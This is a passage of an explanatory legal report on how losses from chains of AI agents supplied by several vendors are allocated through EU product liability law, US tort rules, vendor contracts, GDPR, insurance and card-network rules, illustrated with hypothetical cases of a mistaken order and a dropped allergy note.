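European Union legislation addresses several of these problems. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The software's developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells an agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the injured person need not prove that anyone was careless. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour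 causes.

If the lunch had taken place in an EU country, the guest could claim against B for a defective agent. The guest might also claim against the caterer for the food, because a meal is a product too, and a meal labelled peanut-free that contains peanuts is not as safe as people are entitled to expect.

A is liable for a defective component connected to its product within what the Directive calls the manufacturer's control, which means that A made the connection itself or authorised or consented to it. A does not consent just by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid them. A contract with B would probably be enough. But if A's agent had found B through a public agent card during the task, A could argue that it had only made the connection possible. The guest would answer that A built the agent to make such connections. The Directive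 doesn't settle this point, so courts will have to. If A won, the guest could still claim from B, because B's agent is itself a product.

As a component maker, B also escapes liability if it proves that the fault lay in the design of A's product or in A's instructions. It might argue, for instance, that A chose to send allergies as ordinary comments.

It is less clear whether the Directive covers data tools. Information is not a product under the Directive, so a wrong figure may fall outside it. But a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions can count as a component. The Directive's example is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A live allergen database that B's agent depended on might also qualify.

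The rules on evidence may help the guest most. A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Then come several presumptions, each of which the defendant may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it should have disclosed, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
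- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The guest could benefit from the last of these without explaining how B's model works. However, the duty to disclose falls on defendants, and the Directive leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. If the guest sued only A, they might not be able to get C's records, which is a good reason to sue all three.

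When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them, and no contract between the companies can reduce that compensation. A company that pays can then seek reimbursement from the others under national law. There is an exception for small software companies. If B were one, and A had agreed not to seek reimbursement from it, A would have to bear B's share.

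None of this helps the retailer, because the Directive compensates only human beings. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may.

### From 9 December, but not everywhere

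The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. An agent that A launched in 2025 stays under the old directive of 1985, which left unclear whether it covered software. If A later modifies the agent so substantially that its risks change, the modified version counts as a new product and the new rules apply. A routine update doesn't have that effect.

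A directive instructs governments to pass laws, and until those laws exist, private companies generally have no obligations under it. Germany's Bundestag passed its bill in early October (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria, which Januschewsky (2026) calls a laggard in *Neue Produkthaftung*, closed consultation on its draft on 12 November and had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. A guest who falls ill in Vienna this month may have to rely on the existing Austrian law, which judges should read in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows.

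In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded its return on 22 October 2026, and that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and it gives an injured person no claim for compensation. For losses outside the Product Liability Directive, claimants must rely on each country's own rules of proof.

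### When one company cannot pay

Suppose a court clears the caterer and finds A, B and C equally at fault, so each one's share of the $90,000 is $30,000. If all three are solvent, the guest can recover everything and each vendor ultimately pays $30,000. The choice of rule starts to matter if C goes bankrupt.

Under joint and several liability, the guest can collect the full $90,000 from any one of the companies, and the company that pays must then seek reimbursement from the others. Under several-only liability, each company owes the guest only its own share.

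| Rule, with C insolvent | Guest receives | A bears | B bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, with C's share split between the others | $90,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Joint and several, with A paying first and no splitting of C's share | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Several only | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

So the rule decides whether the other vendors or the guest in hospital must bear C's unpaid $30,000. The case for joint liability is that A and B could at least have looked into C's finances or chosen a partner with insurance, and the guest could do neither. The objection is that A may pay twice its share because it has the most money, even though it was no more careless than the others. That objection is stronger if A never picked C.

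The Directive requires joint and several liability throughout the EU. American states differ, and some mix the two rules. In California, defendants in a negligence case are jointly liable for losses such as medical bills and lost pay, but each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. The guest's $90,000 would fall under joint liability, so the guest could collect all of it from any one of the liable defendants.

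### AB 316 and *Mobley v Workday*

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has also barred any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. In the lunch case, the law covers the caterer and all three vendors, so B could not defend itself by saying that its agent decided on its own to drop the comment.

Srinivasan complains that when several companies' systems interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence of blaming its own software. The broad wording suggests that they all do. The more serious gap is that the law has no rule for dividing the $90,000 among the four defendants. They can still dispute causation and point to the fault of others, so B may argue that A should have marked the allergy as essential.

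A federal case in California shows that an injured outsider can sometimes sue the vendor directly. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, a maker of human-resources systems, and was rejected for all of them. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal employment laws extend to an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. That reasoning would not cover software that mechanically applied the employer's own criteria.

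The agent in that theory is Workday the company, not its software. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. In June 2026 PYMNTS still described the case as one the court had let proceed.

The lunch guest can't simply rely on this theory, because it rests on the wording of employment statutes. But it weakens the assumption that victims must first claim against the deployer. B's agent, like Workday's, took over a judgement that people used to make, and a vendor that sells such a service will find it harder to claim that it only supplies tools.

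### Is existing law enough?

No court appears to have decided a dispute over a chain of agents from several vendors. In June 2026 the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expected such cases but thought they had not fully arrived, according to PYMNTS's summary of its analysis. Mobley's case concerns one vendor and many employers, and the tribunal in Moffatt's case heard from no vendor. The argument over whether tort law can handle these chains therefore rests on analogy.

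Herbosch thinks that it needs refinement rather than replacement, because most of the supposedly new problems are familiar. Doctors also work with uncertain outcomes, and courts have found ways to compensate patients when nobody can be sure that better care would have saved them. Some courts award damages for the lost chance of recovery. If B's carelessness had cut the guest's chance of a safe meal by 40 percentage points, a court that extended this approach might award 40% of the loss, or $36,000, whereas the guest would get nothing under the ordinary standard of proof. Herbosch would like courts to use such methods beyond medicine.

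The argument is weak here because Herbosch merges everyone upstream of the deployer into a single "developer". Herbosch says the same principles would settle the relative liability of separate companies, but doesn't work through a case in which those companies blame each other.

Srinivasan starts from that case and reaches the opposite conclusion. Tort law can hold several wrongdoers liable for one injury, but the guest must first show what each contributed. Srinivasan argues that this is close to impossible without a record of what passed at every handoff, and that a court would have no evidence for dividing the fault. Srinivasan therefore wants legislators to require such records and set a rule for dividing losses, possibly a presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent.

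Missing records are probably a smaller problem for an injured person than Srinivasan suggests. Where liability is joint and several, the guest needs only one solvent company whose carelessness helped cause the illness, and the caterer is an obvious candidate. Missing records matter more in states with several-only liability, where the guest's recovery depends on each company's share, and in later disputes among the companies. They matter most to someone like the retailer, who may have no tort claim.

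American courts have also dealt with victims who could not tell which of several defendants hurt them. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), a patient had his appendix out under anaesthetic and woke with an injured shoulder. The Supreme Court of California let him proceed against the doctors and nurses together and called on them to explain what had happened. The guest is in a similar position, since only the companies know where the allergy note disappeared. But courts have applied *Ybarra* sparingly, and the doctors and nurses had all taken an unconscious patient into their care. To extend the decision to C, a judge would have to accept that a vendor had enough control over the meal to owe the guest an explanation, even though it was two handoffs from the original order and never received the note.

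## How do contracts pass the loss from one vendor to the next?

Tort law seldom compensates a purely financial loss, so the retailer's best hope of recovering its $90,000 is a claim under its contract with A. If A pays, it can try to recover the money from B under their contract, and B can do the same with C. Each contract can limit what one company recovers from the next, and the limits tend to shrink along the chain because vendors usually tie them to their fees, which also tend to get smaller.

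### The clauses that matter

A warranty is a promise about what a company supplies. If A promised that its agent would never exceed the customer's spending limit, the $100,000 payment broke that promise. If A supplied the agent "as is", with no promise about how well it works, the retailer may have no breach to sue over.

Technology contracts also tend to exclude indirect loss. A direct loss follows naturally from the breach, while an indirect or "consequential" loss depends on the customer's particular circumstances. If an ordering agent overspends on unwanted cushions, the money spent looks like a direct loss. But if the surplus fills the stockroom and keeps the shop from selling its usual Christmas goods, the lost profit would probably be indirect. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists lost revenue, regulatory fines and damage to reputation among the most likely results of a faulty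 agent, and notes that standard contracts often exclude them.

The distinction goes back to an English case of 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*, in which a carrier was late delivering a broken mill shaft and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the miller's lost profits because, in its view, the carrier had not known that the delay would keep the mill shut. C is in much the same position as the carrier. It received only a product code, so it could argue that it never took on the risk of a $90,000 loss, even if its contract with B had no cap.

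A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Exclusions apply before the cap, so a party cannot recover a kind of loss the contract excludes, however high the cap is.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses of a stated kind. Most indemnities in technology contracts cover only claims that outsiders bring. Such an indemnity would help the caterer whose guest ate the peanuts, because the guest is an outsider with a claim, but it would not help the retailer, which nobody has sued. To cover the cushions, the indemnity would have to extend to the retailer's own losses.

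Finally, a flow-down clause requires a company to bind its subcontractors to terms it has accepted itself. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, allow a company to share confidential information it receives only with employees, agents and advisers who have accepted equally protective duties, and make the company responsible for everything they do. A similar clause in the retailer's contract could have required A to make B keep every condition the retailer set, including the right to cancel. B would then have owed A a clear duty to preserve that right. But the clause would not raise B's cap unless it also covered the cap.

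### How the $90,000 is split

Suppose each contract caps the vendor's liability at the fees it received over the previous twelve months. The retailer pays A $24,000 a year, A pays B $6,000, and B pays C $1,200. To keep the sums simple, assume that each vendor broke its contract with its customer, that the whole loss counts as direct, and that nobody's own carelessness reduces their damages.

The retailer claims $90,000 from A, receives $24,000, and bears the other $66,000. A recovers $6,000 from B and bears $18,000. B recovers $1,200 from C and bears $4,800, and C bears $1,200.

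Better terms for the retailer change the result as follows:

| Contract terms | Retailer bears | A bears | B bears | C bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three caps apply | $66,000 | $18,000 | $4,800 | $1,200 |
| A's cap triples to $72,000 for acts beyond its authority | $18,000 | $66,000 | $4,800 | $1,200 |
| A gives the retailer an uncapped indemnity | $0 | $84,000 | $4,800 | $1,200 |
| A and B both give uncapped indemnities | $0 | $0 | $88,800 | $1,200 |
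| A, B and C all give uncapped indemnities | $0 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |

These indemnities cover the customer's own losses. If A gives the retailer better terms without getting better terms from B, A bears the extra cost itself. A vendor like A therefore has a strong reason not to promise a customer anything that its own suppliers won't match.

C's refusal would be understandable, since $90,000 is 75 years of its fees. A company that sells stock data for $100 a month can't judge how much each buyer might lose through a wrong number, while the retailer at least knows how much it is about to spend. Making the data company cover such losses would also raise the price for every buyer.

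But caps also weaken the incentive to take care. Under the Learned Hand formula, B was careless to skip a check that cost $1,000 a year and would have removed a 5% yearly chance of a $90,000 loss, which averages $4,500 a year. If the same figures applied to A's ordering agent, the caps would leave A bearing only $18,000 of the loss, or $900 a year on average, so A would save $100 a year by skipping the check.

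The caps do not bind the injured lunch guest, who never agreed to them. Clifford Chance also notes that some legal systems do not let companies exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. But if the guest collected $90,000 from the caterer, and the caterer's contract with A had the same $24,000 cap and no wider indemnity, the caterer could recover at most $24,000 from A in a contract claim and would bear the other $66,000.

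### Privity, and partners that software finds

Under the rule of privity, normally only the parties to a contract can sue on it. B promised its services to A, so the retailer can't sue B for breaking that promise, even though the retailer suffered the loss. The rule has exceptions for outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit. English law, for instance, has let some of them enforce a contract since 1999. Companies can generally avoid the exception by stating that they don't intend to give outsiders this right.

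The construction industry has long dealt with this problem by adding contracts. In Britain, a building's owner often obtains a "collateral warranty" from a subcontractor, a separate promise made directly to the owner. A large retailer could ask B for one. Alternatively, a single firm can take on the whole system. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) describes companies hiring integrators to design, build and operate their agents. The customer then has one main contract to negotiate, although the integrator may still try to exclude the tools it depends on.

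Neither approach works if A's software finds a new partner while the task is running. Suppose A's agent had picked an unknown Vendor D from a public agent card instead of using B. D may have published standard terms, and A may have accepted them without anyone there reading them, because US law allows two programs to form a contract. A's contracts with its own suppliers may also commit it to accepting such terms. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, for example, a customer that accesses a third-party service through OpenAI agrees to that service's terms.

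A cap based on the past year's fees lets a company recover almost nothing from a new partner. If A's agent had paid D $2 for its first job, A could recover only $2. The retailer would still bear $66,000, but A would bear $23,998 instead of $18,000. If D had published no terms, no cap would apply, but A would first have to prove that the exchange created a contract and that D had promised something it failed to deliver.

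### What large suppliers publish

Under large suppliers' standard terms, the customer bears most of the risk of using other companies' agents and tools. Anthropic is not responsible for third-party features that customers choose to use through its services. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, warn customers to use only third-party agents they know and trust, and customers connect outside apps to ChatGPT at their own risk. Microsoft's customer agreement excludes all responsibility for other publishers' products bought through its online store, and Microsoft is not a party to those publishers' terms. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), a June update clarified that these products include AI models that Microsoft neither provides nor sells under its own Azure label.

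Google Cloud's *Service Terms* contain similar language for particular products. For example, a customer can connect another firm's security software through one of Google's network gateways, but only the customer's contract with that firm governs use of the software, and Google accepts no liability for it. In Google's marketplace, Google Cloud or the vendor may require the buyer to accept a separate agreement with the vendor.

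The result is a set of contracts with the platform in the middle. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, a company that connects its service to ChatGPT through an MCP server makes a contract with OpenAI, which also has a contract with the user. OpenAI is the only company with both agreements, but its terms refer a user harmed by a faulty app to the app's developer.

AI vendors promise little about outputs. Anthropic supplies them "as is" and leaves the customer to decide whether they suit the purpose and whether a person should review them. OpenAI went slightly further in its 2025 agreement by warranting that its services would materially match their documentation, but it did not promise accurate content.

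OpenAI's November terms contain the clearest rule on agents' actions. They make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and require them to set suitable limits, review the agents' actions and monitor their accounts. If A sold its ordering agent on the same terms, the retailer could point out that it had set a limit, but A would reply that the retailer had also agreed to review the agent's actions.

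The caps in the cushion example follow the formula in Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which both limit liability to the customer's fees for the previous twelve months. Both also exclude indirect loss, though OpenAI's agreement makes some exceptions. Both exempt indemnities from the cap, but the indemnities the two companies give cover claims over intellectual property, such as copyright. Even these may not apply in a delegation chain, because both companies exclude claims that arise from combining their services with someone else's technology.

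Customers also indemnify vendors, and these indemnities can be broader. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer must cover OpenAI, without a cap, against outsiders' claims related to the customer's application. If A had built its menu agent on OpenAI's model and the lunch guest sued OpenAI, A might have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages. A's claim against OpenAI for a bad output, however, would be limited to a year's fees.

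Salesforce (2026) sets rules for delegation itself. It requires each third-party agent that connects to Salesforce's systems to use its own credentials, and bans chains of agents that hide which agent made the original request. These rules would help an investigator find out who was involved, but they don't entitle anyone to compensation.

### What lawyers tell customers to ask for

These are standard terms, and a customer with enough money at stake can negotiate. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) recommends borrowing from outsourcing contracts, under which one company hires another's staff to run part of its business. The contract would list what the agent may and may not do, and when it must stop and ask a person. The vendor would warrant that the agent will stay within those limits.

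Vorys' *Agentic AI Sliding Toward Services on the Contracting Spectrum* suggests a commitment that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its authorisation, monetary limit or approval rules. Under that wording, A could argue that its agent did not knowingly exceed the limit because it never compared the total with the limit. A promise that the system will block any payment over $20,000 avoids a dispute about what the agent knew.

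Mayer Brown also proposes targets for results, such as processing 99% of invoices correctly. Such a target is useful for judging routine work, but it doesn't protect a customer against a rare, expensive error. If A's agent placed 1,000 orders a year and got 995 right, it would meet a 99% target even if one of the five mistakes cost $90,000. If the contract's only remedy for a missed target is a credit against future fees, the retailer would get a small discount at best.

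For claims by outsiders, Mayer Brown suggests an indemnity covering actions that break the agreed limits. In return, the customer would accept exceptions for its own bad data or faulty set-up, and for anything its staff approved. Under the last exception, A could refuse to cover the guest's claim if a tired manager at the caterer had clicked "approve" on the peanut noodles.

Several firms advise customers to secure access to records before anything goes wrong. Mayer Brown recommends that the vendor keep readable logs of the agent's decisions and let the customer audit them. Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* recommends logs detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions. Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, would prefer customers to be able to monitor the logs in real time. Today's General Counsel's *Be Careful When Contracting Agentic AI to Mitigate Serious Risks* warns that audit rights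 give false comfort unless the customer assigns people to use them. In the cushion chain, audit rights would give the retailer only A's logs, unless A had obtained matching rights from B, and B from C.

A customer can also insist on approving sub-agents. The contract might allow A to hand work only to companies on an agreed list, and require A to give notice before adding another. This would prevent the $2 contract with D, but it would also remove some of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

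Vendors resist open-ended warranties because an AI model can produce different results from the same request, and some will be wrong. According to Mayer Brown, some vendors say they can't even warrant that the product will match its documentation. An agent may also work exactly as designed and still do something nobody expected. *You're Only Liable Twice*, from Technology's Legal Edge, treats whether that would breach a contract as an open question under English law, unless the contract settles it.

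Vendors can reasonably use this argument to refuse to promise that every output will be correct. But it is a poor reason to refuse a promise about a spending limit, because ordinary software can block a $100,000 payment when the limit is $20,000, whatever the model produced. The argument also doesn't help C, whose tool looks up a number without using an AI model. Mayer Brown expects vendors to be more willing to give a warranty when the contract defines the limits more precisely.

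Bargaining power will still decide many cases. Clifford Chance thinks customers paying substantial sums may win higher caps and broader indemnities, but buyers of off-the-shelf products may have no chance to negotiate. A retailer paying $24,000 a year probably has little bargaining power, so it would do better to restrict what the agent can do, for instance by giving it a payment card with a $20,000 limit.

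### A chain of liability set by statute

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already has rules for work that passes from one company to another. The controller is the company that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and another processor that it brings in to help is commonly called a subprocessor.

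Suppose the caterer operates in the EU and B's agent posts the diners' names and allergies on a public web page. The caterer is the controller, A is its processor and B is A's subprocessor. Article 28 affects them in three ways:

- A needed the caterer's written authorisation before bringing in B. If that authorisation was general, A had to announce any new subprocessor and give the caterer a chance to object.
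- A had to impose on B the same data protection duties that it owed the caterer, so the flow-down is compulsory.
- Under Article 28(4), A remains fully liable to the caterer if B fails in those duties. A can't answer that the mistake was B's.

Under Article 82, the diners can claim for distress as well as financial loss. Each company that was involved in the processing and bears some responsibility for the damage is liable for all of it, and a company avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. If the diners' losses came to $90,000 and the caterer paid them in full, the caterer could recover from the other companies the shares that matched their responsibility. It could claim directly from B, although the two have no contract. Article 82 therefore allows the kind of direct claim that privity prevents in the cushion case.

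The GDPR leaves some important matters to the companies. Commercial contracts often cap what a processor owes a controller, and the GDPR doesn't state whether "fully liable" overrides such a cap. The Article 28(4) chain also depends on who counts as a subprocessor. Under Google Cloud's terms, the outside security firms connected through its gateway are not Google's subprocessors. Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* takes the same position on AI models that customers bring themselves, and leaves customers to rely on their own contracts with the model's provider. If the caterer had chosen B itself, A could likewise argue that B was not its subprocessor.

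The rules also make it difficult for an agent to hire unfamiliar vendors. If A's agent passed the allergy list to Vendor D relying only on a public agent card, without authorisation or a data protection contract, A would break Article 28 even if D did its work perfectly. The rules do not apply to the cushions, because a pack size is not personal data.

### Insurance, and companies that cannot pay

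Liability insurance can pay when a company cannot, but insurers are starting to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *Insurers Start Excluding AI Risk in Some Policies* describes three of them and identifies form CG 40 47 as the broadest, because it excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to cover for products and completed work.

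Insurers choose whether to add these forms to a policy. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin had seen a growing number of them apply to state regulators to use the forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026). Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reports that some insurers go further with "absolute" exclusions, which remove cover whenever the use or development of AI is involved.

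The lunch guest suffered a bodily injury, which B's general liability policy would normally cover. If that policy included the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay because B's agent caused the injury by rewriting the order. The retailer's loss is purely financial, and general liability policies don't usually cover such losses even without an AI exclusion. A would need professional liability insurance, often called errors and omissions cover, and would have to check that policy for an AI exclusion as well.

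The law firm Fenwick compares the change to the history of cyber insurance. Old policies had no terms on hacking, so insurers sometimes covered it by accident. They then excluded it and sold separate cyber policies. Separate AI policies have begun to appear too. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for claims arising when an AI system performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own safety standard.

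A buyer of insurance should check what triggers payment and whose mistakes are covered. A policy that pays when an agent's accuracy falls below an agreed level might not cover one disastrous order from an agent that was otherwise performing normally. A policy might also cover A's agent but exclude mistakes that began with B or C, which would leave A uninsured for much of the risk it takes on by delegating.

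If A has no insurance cover and goes bankrupt before paying, the retailer becomes one of A's ordinary creditors. If those creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, the retailer would get $2,400 under the $24,000 cap and bear the other $87,600. Even with an uncapped indemnity, it would get only $9,000. Any money B owes A would go into A's estate for all its creditors, and the retailer could not collect it directly because it has no contract with B.

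A customer can make its position worse by claiming against the wrong company. Under Google Cloud's terms for services bought through a reseller, Google is generally not liable to the extent that the customer has claimed damages from the reseller over the same event. The clause refers to damages claimed, not damages paid, so a customer that pursues a bankrupt reseller might lose part of its claim against Google.

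Some legal systems let the victim claim directly from the bankrupt company's insurer. Britain has a statute for this, and some American states allow similar claims. But the victim generally gets no better rights than the company had under its policy, so an AI exclusion that defeats A's claim would also defeat the retailer's.

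## How do payment networks decide who bears a loss?

Like the retailer and Vendors B and C, most of the companies that handle a card payment have no contracts with one another. Yet when a thief uses a copied card, they usually settle who bears the loss without a lawsuit, because they all accepted the same rules before the payment.

### How a disputed payment travels back

A typical card payment involves five parties. The cardholder pays the merchant. The issuer is the bank that provided the card, and the acquirer is the bank or processor that collects the merchant's card payments. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the issuer with the acquirer and writes the rules.

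Suppose a thief uses a copied card to buy $400 worth of cushions from the retailer, which is now the merchant. The cardholder reports the charge to the issuer. The issuer generally has to reimburse the cardholder first, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, but it may then pass the loss to the merchant's side through a chargeback. A chargeback reverses a payment on one of the grounds the network has listed in advance.

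Visa's guide for merchants describes what happens next. The issuer sends the dispute to the acquirer, which takes the $400 from the retailer's account if the dispute is valid. The retailer can contest it by sending evidence before a deadline. If that fails, the retailer loses both the money and the cushions, and if its account is empty, the acquirer bears the loss. The payment processor Valitor explains that if the issuer and acquirer still disagree, the acquirer can go to arbitration, where Visa makes the final ruling.

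Visa's rules govern the banks in its system, and each merchant takes on obligations through its agreement with its acquirer. A merchant can therefore accept a card from a bank it has never heard of. If 1,000 issuers each needed a separate contract with each of a million merchants, there would be a billion contracts.

A chargeback would not get the retailer its money back for the cushions it ordered. Visa's grounds for a chargeback include fraud, wrong amounts, and goods that are defective or never arrive, but the supplier charged the amount on the order and delivered what the order listed.

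### The chip-card shift

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief can copy that data onto a blank card. A chip generates a new code for each purchase. In the United States, issuers used to bear most in-store fraud losses, which gave merchants little reason to pay for terminals that could read chips. The card networks gave merchants a reason by changing who paid for counterfeit fraud, though the government did not require the new terminals.

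Under Visa's *EMV Liability Shift*, which took effect on 1 October 2015, the merchant bears the loss from a counterfeit card used in its shop if the issuer had provided a chip card but the merchant could not read chips. The issuer bears the loss if both sides had adopted chips or if neither had. EMV Connection (2017) lists twelve networks that adopted the shift for counterfeit cards. Visa excluded online payments and lost or stolen cards. Mastercard, American Express and Discover also moved losses on lost or stolen cards to the side with the weaker security (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*). The shift for fuel pumps was originally set for October 2017, then postponed to October 2020.

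Under Visa's *EMV Liability Shift Counterfeit Fraud, Condition 10.1*, an issuer only has to establish that the counterfeit was of a chip card and that either the terminal could not read chips or the acquirer failed to send the full chip data. The merchant can defend itself with a record showing that the terminal read the chip and that the full data went through, and the outcome does not depend on whether the cashier was careless.

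That simplicity hurt some merchants who had installed chip terminals by October 2015 but were still waiting for the certification they needed to use them, because they bore counterfeit losses anyway. Visa later gave them some relief, which lasted until April 2018. From July 2016, issuers could not charge back counterfeit payments under $25, and from October 2016, issuers bore the loss after the tenth counterfeit payment on an account.

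Counterfeit fraud at US merchants with chip terminals fell by 80%, according to Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019). The drop was from the quarter ending in September 2015 to the quarter ending in September 2018, according to a Visa infographic. The figure excludes merchants without chip terminals, where copied cards still worked.

Hayashi and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compared processors' data on merchants' fraud losses from a year before the shift with data from the first year after it. For in-store payments by signature, merchants' losses rose from $102 to $688 per $1 million of sales. Merchants lost $2 per million on chip payments and $924 on magnetic-stripe payments. Total fraud on stripe payments had not risen in that period, so most of the increase probably came from the new rule moving losses from issuers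 to merchants.

The incentive appears to have worked. Chip payments made up 46% of in-store sales by value at grocery stores and 32% at department stores, both of which had high losses on stripe payments. The share was 13% at restaurants, which had lower losses. Large chains may also have got their terminals certified sooner, so fear of losses may not explain the whole difference.

Fraud on remote payments, which include online purchases, increased. For credit cards, it rose from $15.50 per $10,000 of payments in 2015 to $18.70 in 2016, according to Federal Reserve figures that Hayashi and colleagues cite. Remote payment fraud also grew in many other countries after they adopted chips. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from thieves who had given up on copied cards, but a chip offers no protection when someone types a stolen number into a website.

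### Authentication online

Merchants generally bear fraud losses on online payments, but they can shift these losses to the card's issuer by using 3-D Secure. During checkout, the merchant's software sends the issuer a request to confirm that the buyer is the cardholder, and the issuer might do so by requesting approval in its banking app.

In Visa's version, Visa Secure, a successful check protects the merchant from fraud disputes. The merchant is also protected if it tried to run the check and the issuer or cardholder did not take part, but not if it never tried. Each payment carries a code (5, 6 or 7) that records which of these happened, so the banks don't have to reconstruct the checkout.

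The protection covers only fraud, so a buyer who receives torn cushions can still dispute the payment. The details vary by region and network. TabaPay's *New Pilot Program Impacting Liability Shift for Mastercard 3-D Secure Transactions* describes a pilot in which the issuer receives data on some riskier payments without challenging the buyer, and the merchant then bears any fraud loss.

### What a US consumer can lose

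Network rules divide losses among companies, but the law limits the consumer's share. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

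If a thief uses a lost or stolen card, the consumer's maximum loss depends on when the consumer reports it. America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* gives three levels:

- The limit is $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft.
- It is $500 if the consumer takes longer but reports within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first unauthorised transfer.
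- There is no limit on transfers that take place after those 60 days and before the consumer reports the problem.

Under the statute, the bank can charge the consumer for losses caused by late reporting only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented them (Justia's *2016 US Code*, 2016). The bank also can't charge the consumer anything unless it gave certain disclosures beforehand, including whom to notify (Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*).

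Carelessness does not raise these limits. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, says they apply even to someone who writes a PIN on the card itself. Visa's own policy is usually more generous. Visa (2024) requires issuers to reduce a cardholder's liability to zero, but allows them to hold a negligent cardholder liable for more. The policy also excludes corporate and purchasing cards, which a business like the retailer might use.

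The rule is different when the consumer gave access to the person who took the money. If a woman gives her nephew her debit card and PIN to buy groceries and he withdraws $1,000 for himself, the withdrawal does not count as unauthorised. She bears the loss from any withdrawal he makes before she tells the bank that he no longer has permission, and she would have to recover the money from him.

A bank can offer consumers more protection than Regulation E requires, but no contract can waive the rights the regulation gives them. Regulation E does not cover business accounts, so it does not protect the retailer.

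### Reimbursement first in the UK

A consumer who is tricked into sending money to a scammer generally has no claim under Regulation E, because the consumer started the transfer. The UK does cover many losses from these scams, which it calls authorised push payment scams. Since 7 October 2024, the firm that sent the payment has usually had to reimburse the victim within five business days, and the firm that received the money bears half the cost.

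Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, describes the scheme's limits. The scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay through Faster Payments or CHAPS, two domestic systems. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 and need not pay more than £85,000 per claim. It can refuse to reimburse people who took too little care, unless a vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. Payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges and ordinary disputes about goods don't qualify.

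The equal split applies regardless of which firm could have done more to stop the scam. It gives receiving firms a reason to look for scammers among their own customers. They lacked that reason before because they generally didn't reimburse anyone.

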